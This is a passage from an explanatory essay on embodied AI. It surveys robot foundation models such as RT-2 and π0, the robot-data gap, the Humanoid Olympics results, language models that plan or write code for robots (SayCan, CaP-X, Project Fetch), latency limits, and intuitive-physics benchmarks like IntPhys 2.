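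- Institutions, the rules and norms that support cooperation: a city sets a congestion charge that leaves its drivers better off overall.

Humphrey's apes mainly needed to understand one another, and Tomasello's children also communicate in order to help. Commitment and institutions depend less on the abilities of any one agent. A contract can make a promise credible even if neither party is good at reading the other, so AI agents with mediocre social insight might still cooperate well under good rules. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents that cooperate well with one another can also use those skills to exclude or coerce others.

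### Whether text can stand in for company

Dafoe and colleagues wrote two years before ChatGPT appeared. Language models have since provided grounds for objecting to the whole argument, because they learn from the written record of human social life, including negotiations, quarrels, apologies, novels and advice columns. Predicting the next line of a quarrel is easier for a system that keeps track of what each person believes and wants. So language models may acquire social skills without living among others, just as they may have acquired some physical knowledge from writers who have bodies.

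Humphrey's view of literature gives this objection some support. He thought that much of the best published work on social interaction was literature, and that Aesop and Dickens had contributed as much as the scientists. The cultural intelligence hypothesis also supports it up to a point. Under that hypothesis, children need their social skills to absorb the accumulated knowledge of their group. Language models absorb an enormous amount of that knowledge without being raised by anyone.

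*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from one mind to another. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants.

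Farrell and colleagues argue that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it as evidence comes in, and devise new goals. They accept that an artificial system might do this one day, but they don't think scaling up today's designs will produce one. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in *AI as social technology* (2026), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and called it "a category error" to see today's models as early versions of agents with their own motives.

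This description fits a chatbot better than a coding agent, which acts, sees the result and revises its program. Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be least accurate in situations that are new or rare in their training data. That expectation is already a poor guide to what models can do in mathematics, where they have helped to solve long-standing open problems. A possible defense is that mistakes are harder to undo in social life. A model can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that works, but a negotiator who insults the other side can't start again.

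If text passes on social skill, models should get better at social tasks as they improve generally, without special training, and should cope with unfamiliar partners and invented games. If models are instead cultural technologies, they should do well in exchanges that people have often written down, such as haggling over a used car, and much worse with a partner whose customs have never been written down. Researchers who think models lack social life itself should expect practice with live partners to add something that more text doesn't.

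Written tests can't easily separate these possibilities, because the right answers often resemble text that the models have read. In work by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, good behavior in written scenarios didn't carry over to a simulated robot. In 1976, Humphrey suggested a better kind of test, in which the subject can reach its goal only by adapting to conditions that keep changing, partly because of its own actions. He thought the subject's partner could be a "social robot", a computer-controlled device that responded to the subject. Researchers now run similar tests on AI systems, pairing them with partners they have never met or placing them in social dilemmas.

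## The view that models need large amounts of robot data

Models can learn how people haggle or apologize from text because people have written about it so often. Hardly anybody has written down how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that everyone already knows how to do it and nobody knows how to put it into words. A master violinist's instructions are only a starting point for a student, who still has to practice. A robot starts with less skill than the student because it doesn't yet know how to hold anything.

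Physical Intelligence concludes that models have to learn such skills from recordings of physical action. On this view, Moravec's paradox mostly reflects a shortage of data.

People who build robot models usually start from a language model that has already learned from text and images, then train it on recordings of robots. They think the web can teach a robot what a teapot is and that tea goes in it, but not how to pick the teapot up.

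### Movements written as text

The first VLA was Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). It was a vision-language model, which reads images and text and writes text, trained further on robot demonstrations. Thirteen robots had recorded the demonstrations in an office kitchen over 17 months, and Williams puts the total at 130,000.

A vision-language model can only produce tokens, so the researchers wrote movements as tokens. The robot then works as follows:

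1. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, such as to pick up a chocolate bar.
2. It produces eight whole numbers, for example 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The first number signals whether to continue or stop. Three more move the gripper along the three axes of space, three rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens.
3. Software converts the numbers into distances and angles, and the arm moves.
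4. The camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats.

Each movement number is one of 256 equal steps across a fixed range, so a number near 128, the middle, means little movement in that direction. If the range were 20 cm, each step would be a little under a millimeter.

In training, the image and the instruction form a question, and the eight numbers are the answer. Brohan and colleagues kept questions about web images in the training data so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned from the web. This worked better than training on robot data alone.

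The researchers tested RT-2 in about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, it did about as well as its much smaller predecessor, RT-1, which hadn't started from a vision-language model. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded about twice as often as RT-1. It could also follow instructions that relied on knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to a picture of a heart. The same kind of network did very poorly when trained from scratch, without the web knowledge.

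But RT-2 didn't learn new motions from the web. It applied the movements in its robot data to new objects and requests, as Brohan and colleagues had expected. This is good evidence for the division of labor that robot-model builders propose, at least for models of that period.

RT-2 was also slow. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on a cloud service and issued one to three commands a second.

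### Generating a second of movement at once

Physical Intelligence's first model, π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), attaches a 300-million-parameter network, called the action expert, to a vision-language model with three billion parameters. The action expert generates a whole sequence of movements at once.

For a robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, one action consists of 14 numbers. π0's batch of 50 actions is then 700 numbers, which cover one second of movement at 50 Hz. The largest RT-2 sent its robot at most 24 numbers a second.

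The method is flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a sensible movement. In training, the computer takes a recorded sequence of actions $A$, generates random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network takes the mixture, the camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles as input. It learns to predict $A - \varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement.

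When the robot is working, the network starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the change it predicts. For example, if one of the 700 numbers starts at −0.2 and its right value is 0.8, the ideal prediction is 1.0, so each step adds 0.1 and the tenth reaches 0.8.

Starting from noise helps when a task can be done well in more than one way. If half the demonstrations go around a vase on the left and half on the right, a model that learns the average will knock the vase over. With flow matching, the random starting point determines whether the robot goes left or right.

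Black and colleagues trained π0 in two stages. It first learned from over 10,000 hours of robot data covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, along with public datasets. This data was deliberately varied and included mistakes, so that the model could learn to recover from them. For difficult jobs, the researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a smaller set of good demonstrations. The simplest tasks needed five hours of demonstrations and the hardest 100 or more.

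The broad first stage of training reduces the data needed later. On the task of putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 and models built for learning from small datasets did about equally well with five hours of demonstrations, but π0 did significantly better with only one hour. Each comparison had only ten trials per task, though, so smaller differences in the paper don't mean much.

### One model to plan, another to move

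A robot that can move smoothly still has to decide what to do next, so many systems pair a reasoning model that plans with a VLA that controls movement. The planner can take seconds to produce a plan while the VLA keeps issuing commands.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. In its example, someone asks a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, looks up the rules online, examines the objects and decides where each belongs. It then gives the VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5, one instruction at a time in ordinary language and estimates whether each step has succeeded.

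The idea of using a language model as a planner is older than VLAs. Google's SayCan had language models break tasks into steps in 2022, but as Williams explains, the robot's movements held it back more than the planning did. Black and colleagues found that even a capable VLA, π0, did better when a human expert gave it one small step at a time, such as picking up a napkin, than when it got only the overall task. A planning model also helped, but less than the human did.

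*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) added pictures to the instructions. A separate image generator draws what the cameras should show once the current step is done. The pictures can show details that words leave out, such as how to grip a refrigerator handle. The system draws a new picture whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed, and the robot keeps moving while the picture is being drawn.

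This design lets people teach a robot a new task partly by talking to it. In its *π0.7* announcement (2026), Physical Intelligence describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. When it searched its training data, it found only two recordings of its robots handling an air fryer, plus some related data from a public collection. On its own, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better with step-by-step spoken or written guidance, and after several such sessions the researchers trained the planner to give the same instructions itself. So words can convey part of a skill if the robot can already perform the basic movements.

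### Where robot data comes from

Teleoperation gives the most direct data, but it is slow. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the package-sorting robot company Ambi Robotics, compares teleoperation to puppetry in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025).

Video of people at work is far more plentiful than robot data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doesn't expect computers to recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by filming from the worker's viewpoint and labeling the hand movements. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) describes a VLA trained on 20,854 hours of such video. It reports a log-linear relationship between the amount of video and the model's results on held-out data, meaning that each doubling of the video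 improves the results by about the same amount.

Human video seems to work best when added to robot data. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video helped only once a model had trained on sufficiently varied robot recordings. With enough variety, human video nearly doubled performance in situations the model had seen only in that video. The robot maker Figure reports a larger effect. According to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior.

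Goldberg thinks simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is unreliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure well enough to simulate. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

A robot can also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. It tries a task repeatedly, and training makes the actions that led to good results more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method to train specialist models for jobs such as making espresso and folding laundry, then used recordings of their practice to train π0.7.

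Many recorded attempts are slow or clumsy, and a model that imitates all of them will be mediocre. Ai and colleagues therefore labeled each recording with how long the attempt took, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made a mistake. When running the model, they prompt it for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. π0.7 matched the specialists' success rates, and it worked faster on laundry and box building. It did worse on all of these jobs when the researchers left out either the labels or the recordings of autonomous attempts.

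### The 100,000-year gap

In the best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing, Goldberg calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings. He wrote that if robots need as much data as chatbots did, and companies keep collecting it at the same speed, a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years.

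The estimate of 100,000 years of reading is about right. The 20 trillion words of training text in LeCun's 2026 lecture would take about 150,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. But at LeCun's rate for the human eye, an hour of vision contains roughly 100,000 times as many bytes as an hour of reading, so a year of robot video could match 100,000 years of text in bytes. Neither hours nor bytes measure how many different situations the data covers, which probably matters most.

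The assumption about collection speed is already out of date. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi robot model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, more than 11 years' worth and a tenfold increase in little over a year. Robot data would reach Goldberg's figure in about four more years if it kept growing tenfold a year, or in about 13 if it only doubled each year.

Robots may also need less data than chatbots, because VLAs already start from models trained on the web. Some skills carry over between robots. π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry data, and it had to use a different folding technique from the one in its recordings. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience but were using those arms for the first time.

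Goldberg accepts that models trained on large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doesn't expect it to take 100,000 years. He proposes getting there sooner by putting robots to work. Waymo's robotaxis and Ambi's package sorters record data as they earn money, and that data improves them and helps them take on related jobs. He calls this a data flywheel. Both companies combine learned models with conventional engineering to make the robots reliable enough for commercial use from the start.

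Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. That is 22 times as much as the largest dataset in Goldberg's comparison, but it hasn't produced a general-purpose robot because nearly all of it comes from handling packages. A fleet can collect many hours of data quickly, but its data becomes more varied only as fast as its robots take on new kinds of paid work. Homes would provide the most variety, but robots aren't yet reliable enough to do much paid work there.

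### The Humanoid Olympics

The builders of robot models got their best evidence from a contest that someone else designed. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson, disappointed by a robot sports event in Beijing, set 15 household tasks as an alternative in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). He chose them to go beyond what robots could do by imitating people. In his view, the robots of the time had no sense of touch or force feedback at the wrist, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and were accurate to about 1 to 3 cm.

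Physical Intelligence published its results that December. It had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using under nine hours of new data for most tasks. The tasks it completed are in bold:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever | **Self-closing pull door with a lever** |
| Laundry | **Fold an inside-out T-shirt** | **Turn a sock inside-out** | Hang up a dress shirt |
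| Tools | **Clean a window** | **Make a peanut butter sandwich** | **Use a key** |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks | **Use a dog poop bag** | Peel an orange |
| Wet jobs | **Wipe a counter** | **Wash peanut butter off the gripper** | **Wash a greasy pan** |

That makes ten, while Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11, presumably including the orange. The robot peeled an orange, but with a tool, which the rules forbid. In the dress shirt task, which Holson had put 3 to 10 years away, its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. In the key task, the robot picked the key up from a table, but Holson's rules called for dropping a key ring into its hand.

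Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensing, which Physical Intelligence's robots don't have. Instead, a wrist camera records the rubber fingers deforming or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model apparently learns to judge force from the images. At least for these tasks, more demonstrations could make up for the lack of touch.

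The robots were far from reliable. On average, they succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. A medal requires only one uncut video at normal speed, in which the robot takes no more than ten times as long as Holson did.

Physical Intelligence also tested what the earlier robot training contributed by fine-tuning an ordinary vision-language model that hadn't gone through π0.6's training on robot data. That model didsucceed at any of the tasks and its average progress was 9%, while the fine-tuned π0.6 had a 52% success rate. The gap is too large to be due to chance. A few hours of demonstrations were enough only for a model that had already learned from many other robot tasks.

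By April 2026, models no longer always needed fine-tuning for each task. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 closely matched the fine-tuned models on several Olympic tasks, including the sandwich and the door, without being fine-tuned for any of them. Its training data included these tasks, so the result is stronger evidence that one model can hold many skills than that it can learn new ones.

Holson is still unsure how far the results extend. He told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times more data. Before the contest he thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now thinks they are at least six years away. Physical Intelligence's product still depends on some data from each customer. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced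 the service that October, invites developers to upload recordings and fine-tune the company's models for their own robots.

The comparison with an ordinary vision-language model also does not test coding agents, which can revise their programs after each failed attempt. The vision-language model had to learn movement from a few hours of demonstrations and then act directly, as a VLA does.

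## The view that general-purpose language models can run robots

If a general-purpose language model can operate a robot without any robot training, the shortage of robot recordings matters much less. Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, thinks models could do this soon. Language models already use calculators, web search and computers as tools, and Isola sees a robot as one more tool that the model could control from the cloud.

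Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have adapted to that type of machine, so adding new abilities is slow, deliberate work. Isola proposes that the owner simply let a general-purpose language model read the robot's sensors and send it commands. The robot needs no new motors, sensors or chips, and a software update might be enough to connect it. The same model could control a car as easily as a factory arm, and every connected machine would benefit when the model improved. Isola grants that dedicated systems still perform far better than robots controlled by a language model, but argues that new abilities would spread through existing machines much faster than they do now.

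Researchers had long thought language models too slow to run robots and too weak at spatial reasoning and cause and effect. GPT-6 Astra changed some minds in September 2026. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that it scored higher than all 40 policies then listed for RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, while the earlier GPT-5.5 ranked 33rd. Wang Xingxing, who founded the robot maker Unitree, said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, according to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

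### Five ways to connect a model to a robot

The table runs roughly from the most abstract connection to the least:

| Connection | What the model sends | What controls the fast movements |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ready-made skills | The name of a skill, such as "pick up the sponge" | The skill |
| Supervising a pretrained policy | Instructions to the policy, or corrections to the movements it proposes | The policy |
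| Writing control code | A program that reads the sensors and issues commands | The program |
| Training a policy by reinforcement learning | A scoring rule and a training set-up | The trained policy |
| Direct control | Target positions for the gripper, or motor torques (turning forces) | Planning software for target positions, nothing for torques |

A model has to keep up with the physics only if it sets motor torques. Otherwise, faster software moves the joints, and someone or something has to supply that software.

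### SayCan and ready-made skills

Google's SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described seven months before ChatGPT appeared, used the most abstract connection. Its robot worked in an office kitchen and had 551 skills, such as finding a sponge or opening a drawer, each with a short description in words. If someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which this robot couldn't use. SayCan limits the model to what the robot can do:

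1. The language model rates how likely each skill is to be a useful next step.
2. A second network estimates, from the camera image, the chance that the robot would succeed at each skill right now.
3. SayCan multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The system adds that step to the text and repeats the process until "done" gets the highest product.

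The multiplication rests on the assumption that a skill that fails makes no progress, so

$$P(\text{progress}) \propto P(\text{skill is useful}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds now})$$

Suppose the model gives "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a score of 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the robot has only a 0.1 chance of picking one up, but a 0.9 chance of finding one. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once a sponge is in front of the camera, the chance of picking it up rises to perhaps 0.9, and the robot chooses that skill instead.

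Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. Without the estimates of whether each skill would succeed, only 67% of the plans were correct. Replacing the language model, PaLM, with a smaller one, FLAN, cut the completion rate to 61%, although the robot's skills stayed the same. This was early evidence that a better language model improves a robot's performance.

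A better language model couldn't have fixed some of SayCan's problems. When the researchers added skills for handling drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only a third, because the drawer skills kept failing. SayCan also chooses its actions from a list of skills, so it can't do anything that isn't on the list.

### Supervising, training and direct control

Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a VLA on simulated kitchen tasks, where they could accept, adjust or replace each movement it proposed. On the VLA's familiar tasks, every language model did worse than the VLA on its own. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models, did worse because it overruled movements that would have worked. On three new tasks that the VLA never completed, some of the newer models had a little success. Supervision therefore seems most useful on tasks the VLA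 can't do alone.

For legged robots, the language model can send forward, sideways and turning speeds to a ready-made walking policy. Berman and colleagues tried this on a real robot dog, with a crosshair at the center of the camera image to help the model judge direction. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can to the left of the crosshair, judged it to be out of the way and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the can and dragged the can for a couple of meters. The mistake was in the language model's spatial judgment, not the walking policy. In simulation, giving the models the robot's heading in degrees improved results for all of them.

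A language model can also train a new policy as an engineer would, by writing the reward function (the formula that scores each attempt), designing the network and setting the training schedule. Berman and colleagues gave the models up to four hours and a GPU to do this for simulated legged robots. The resulting policy can run without the language model, but far more can go wrong in training one than in writing a short program. On simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better by writing a controller than by training a policy. None of them got the humanoid to stand up from the floor by any method.

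The least abstract approach has improved most visibly since. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra look at images from three cameras and specify a position, orientation and opening for each gripper. Ordinary planning software then found a path for the arm. The model scored no better when it could choose from named operations, much as in SayCan, than when it gave plain numerical targets. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a company's test on one two-armed robot, Toropov (2026) also found that Astra did much worse when it selected preset movements from text descriptions than when it worked out the movements from camera images. Language models needed ready-made skills to control robots in 2022, but those skills may now limit how well they control arms.

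Wang and colleagues watched recordings of the failures and found that the planning software occasionally swept the arm across the table before the model saw anything. They then stopped every motion after about 0.8 seconds to show the model new images. The largest gain came from giving the model depth estimates and letting it run code to convert a point in an image into a position in space. These and a few other changes raised Astra's score from 29.7 to 50.3 out of 100 without extra training, so much of the model's apparent weakness was in the software around it.

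### Writing the robot's program

A coding agent's cycle of writing, running and revising a program also works when the program moves a robot arm. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (January 2026), Tsui, Fang and Hwu applied an unmodified agent framework built for software engineering to robot manipulation.

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can control robots by having twelve of them write programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other. The researchers varied how much the models had to program themselves. At one extreme, a single command could grasp a named object. At the other, the model had to combine separate tools for finding the object in an image, measuring its distance, planning a grasp and calculating the joint angles.

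The models did better when the commands were more ready-made. With only the basic tools and a single attempt, none of them matched programs that seven of the researchers had written and debugged, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. If models depend on commands designed by people, someone has to design them for each kind of robot and task, which is a problem for Isola's argument.

The models did better when they had several turns and could read their program's output and error messages, but worse when they also got raw camera images between turns. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models rarely train on code and pictures of robots together. Having a separate model describe in words what had changed in the scene worked better than either approach.

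The agent CaP-Agent0 applies these lessons and uses only the basic tools. It gets the written descriptions and nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. At each turn it generates nine candidate programs, and another model merges them into one. The agent matched or beat the human-written code on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favors the agent somewhat, since it could examine the result and write more code, while the human programs ran once. The helper functions also came from programs for the same seven tasks, although they were meant to be general.

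Fu and colleagues then compared the agent with three VLAs on 30 other simulated tasks. They either swapped the starting positions of the objects or changed the instruction, for example from putting the moka pot on the stove to putting the frying pan there. These are average success rates across three groups of tasks:

| | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped positions | 0% | 0% | 25% | 20% |
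| Changed instruction | 0% | 0% | 1% | 16% |

Unlike the VLAs, the agent had not trained on robot demonstrations. It did about as well as the best VLA when objects moved, and much better when the instruction changed, because it worked from the new instruction rather than from ones seen in training. But it still failed at least four times in five, which is too often for practical use. These results also predate GPT-6 Astra, since CaP-Agent0 used language models from late 2025.

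Looking and trying again was also useful for a robot on wheels. Asked to pick up a radio, the agent succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, compared with 9 for the human-written program. The program often lost sight of the radio when the robot drove too close, whereas the agent moved the robot back to get a better view. With so few attempts, the difference in success could be chance, but moving back was a sensible response.

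### Project Fetch

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a model could use an unfamiliar machine, in this case a robot dog. It randomly split eight employees, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, couldn't do the task alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

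In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt most of the same tasks on its own, three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The model had to connect to the dog's camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), write a program for driving the dog, track its path and detect the ball.

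On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 averaged under 10 minutes. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, and much of that code worked the first time.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it toward the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. This takes constant small corrections as the ball rolls off course. People steering the dog by hand learned to do it with practice. The employees who tried to program the dog to fetch had failed as well, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

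The times measure how quickly Claude writes software compared with people new to robotics, so they give little evidence of how it compares with a robotics engineer. Ilie and colleagues also point out that no task involved low-level control, such as developing a policy for the dog's joints. The result does support Isola on one point, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics and the gain in ten months came from general progress.

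Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a similar result from a test by Andon Labs, in which 15 models wrote software for a drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. On four of five subtasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did at least as well as the solutions that Andon's staff had written with coding agents. It did worse on the fifth, building a 3D model of the office from video. Errors in its map led to errors in navigation, and the real drone flew at a wall mistaken for a doorway.

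Models can also carry over lessons from practice without retraining. In the humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, each model practiced a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written, which it then used in ten new rooms.

### Which tasks can wait

The main objection to running robots with general-purpose language models is that the models are too slow. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, 200 to 400 times the rate of 0.2 to 0.4 a second that Berman and colleagues measured for the models in July 2026. A model ten times faster would still be at least 20 times too slow.

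Those rates are for models that answer without reasoning first. With reasoning set high, Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds a turn. The Galbot team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, needed 250 calls to Astra, averaging 40 seconds each, for a 30-second run of locomotion in simulation. The simulator was paused during these calls, which took about two and three quarter hours in total.

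A robot arm that sorts blocks, plays chess or paints a picture can wait for a language model to choose its next action, because nothing changes in the meantime. Berman and colleagues didn't pause the simulator when they tested a fixed arm. They think it is already plausible for a language model to control a stationary arm in laboratories and light manufacturing.

Some robot tasks allow pauses but have a time limit. Huxiu mentions a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part. In one test the article cites, Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a decision, so at that speed it could make about two decisions per part.

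Other tasks go wrong if the robot pauses. Water keeps flowing out of a tilted kettle, and a person handing over a cup won't hold it out for long. Even short delays matter when a robot is in continuous contact with an object. According to *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), such work typically needs a new command at least every 33 milliseconds. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested how delays of a fraction of a second affect VLAs. Pauses did the most harm when the robot was letting go of an object or moving something jointed. Grasping objects and setting them down suffered more from out-of-date images than from pauses. The longest delay reported in that comparison was 200 milliseconds, and a language model's delay is at least ten times longer.

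### Lost connections and sudden changes

Faster models wouldn't fully answer the objection, because the largest ones run in data centers. A signal often takes tens of milliseconds to get there and back, which is longer than a legged robot can go between commands. Even an instant answer would often arrive too late to keep a humanoid upright.

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot and that robots would probably still need a small local model in case the internet went down. Isola warns that hackers may also be able to get into anything a model can control over the internet.

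Shen also thinks Astra doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. Wang and colleagues limit each motion to 0.8 seconds, which helps a little because the arm never moves for longer than that without new images. But the robot stands still after each motion while the model computes the next one, so it can't catch a glass that someone knocks over.

The usual reply is to pair the general-purpose model with a small local one that handles whatever has to be fast, as many robot systems already do. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, the CaP-X team also proposes this, with a coding agent handling the overall logic and recovery from mistakes while a vision-language-action model handles fine movements. People arguably work in a similar way, since they can decide what to cook without thinking about their balance.

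Separating a robot's planner from its skills also has a drawback. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a system, run entirely on local models, in which the robot keeps carrying out skills while the planner generates a new plan. When the plan arrives, the system has to reconcile it with what the robot has done in the meantime. This used less planning effort than stopping to wait for each plan, but the robot succeeded less often.

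If a language model relies on a local fast layer, Isola's argument also depends on which controllers are available. Industrial arms, drones and robot dogs already come with software that handles their fast movements, so a language model could start using them quickly, as one did in Project Fetch. Few robots come with a controller for folding a shirt or scrubbing a pan. Someone would have to train one, probably on robot data, unless the language model could write or train it itself.

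*当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports from a conference in Shanghai that the robotics founder Xu Huazhe had tested Astra on chopsticks. Astra could pick one up from the table, turn it and hand it over, which earlier models couldn't do, but it couldn't yet push things around with the chopsticks, stack boxes or fold clothes. Wang Qian, who runs the robot-model company X Square Robot, argued at the same event that to close that gap, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to collect physical data, build simulators and deal with hardware, which in his view would make them just another robotics company.

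## Do AI systems know how the physical world behaves?

When a robot drops a cup, its controller may have failed to predict the slip, or it may have predicted the slip but closed the gripper too late. The four views of the gap lead to different expectations about which happens more often. Someone who thinks AI needs a body should expect models to fail even on tests that require no movement, such as judging whether an event in a video is physically possible. Builders of robot models mostly rely on the web for general knowledge and on robot data for skill. Isola's position would gain support if general improvements in language models also improved their results on physical tests. The view that AI needs social life hardly bears on this question.

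### Spotting impossible events

Psychologists test whether babies expect one object to be able to pass through another by timing how long they look at possible and seemingly impossible events, a method called violation of expectation. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until the infants lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind it. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung all the way through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had just lost interest in that movement. This suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there.

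A video model can take a similar test, with prediction error in place of looking time. Software cuts the video into short overlapping stretches. For each stretch, the model predicts the later frames from the earlier ones, and the software measures how far off the prediction was. Researchers call this error the model's surprise. One simple version averages it over the whole video:

$$S = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W} \lVert \hat{z}_w - z_w \rVert$$

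Here $W$ is the number of stretches, $z_w$ is the model's summary of the actual frames, and $\hat{z}_w$ is its predicted summary. Given two videos that differ only in one impossible event, the model is right if $S$ is larger for the video with that event. Random guessing gets half the pairs right.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,416 such videos, made with video game software. They test whether a model expects objects to persist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. Rolling straight on is impossible if a brick blocks the path, and changing course is impossible if there is no brick. A model that always expects the ball to roll straight therefore gets only half of these videos right.

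People watched one video at a time and rated how plausible it was, with three people rating each video. Language models answered whether the video was plausible. These were the results in 2025, including those on an older and simpler test, IntPhys:

| Correct answers | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA (video model) | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
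| V-JEPA 2 (video model) | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B (video model) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | not given | 53.8% | 53.2% |

The scores overstate the models' abilities. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result, often out of about a dozen runs with different settings. The video models also had an easier task, since they compared the two videos in each pair. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right, or 56.4%. The 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so it may have done no better than guessing.

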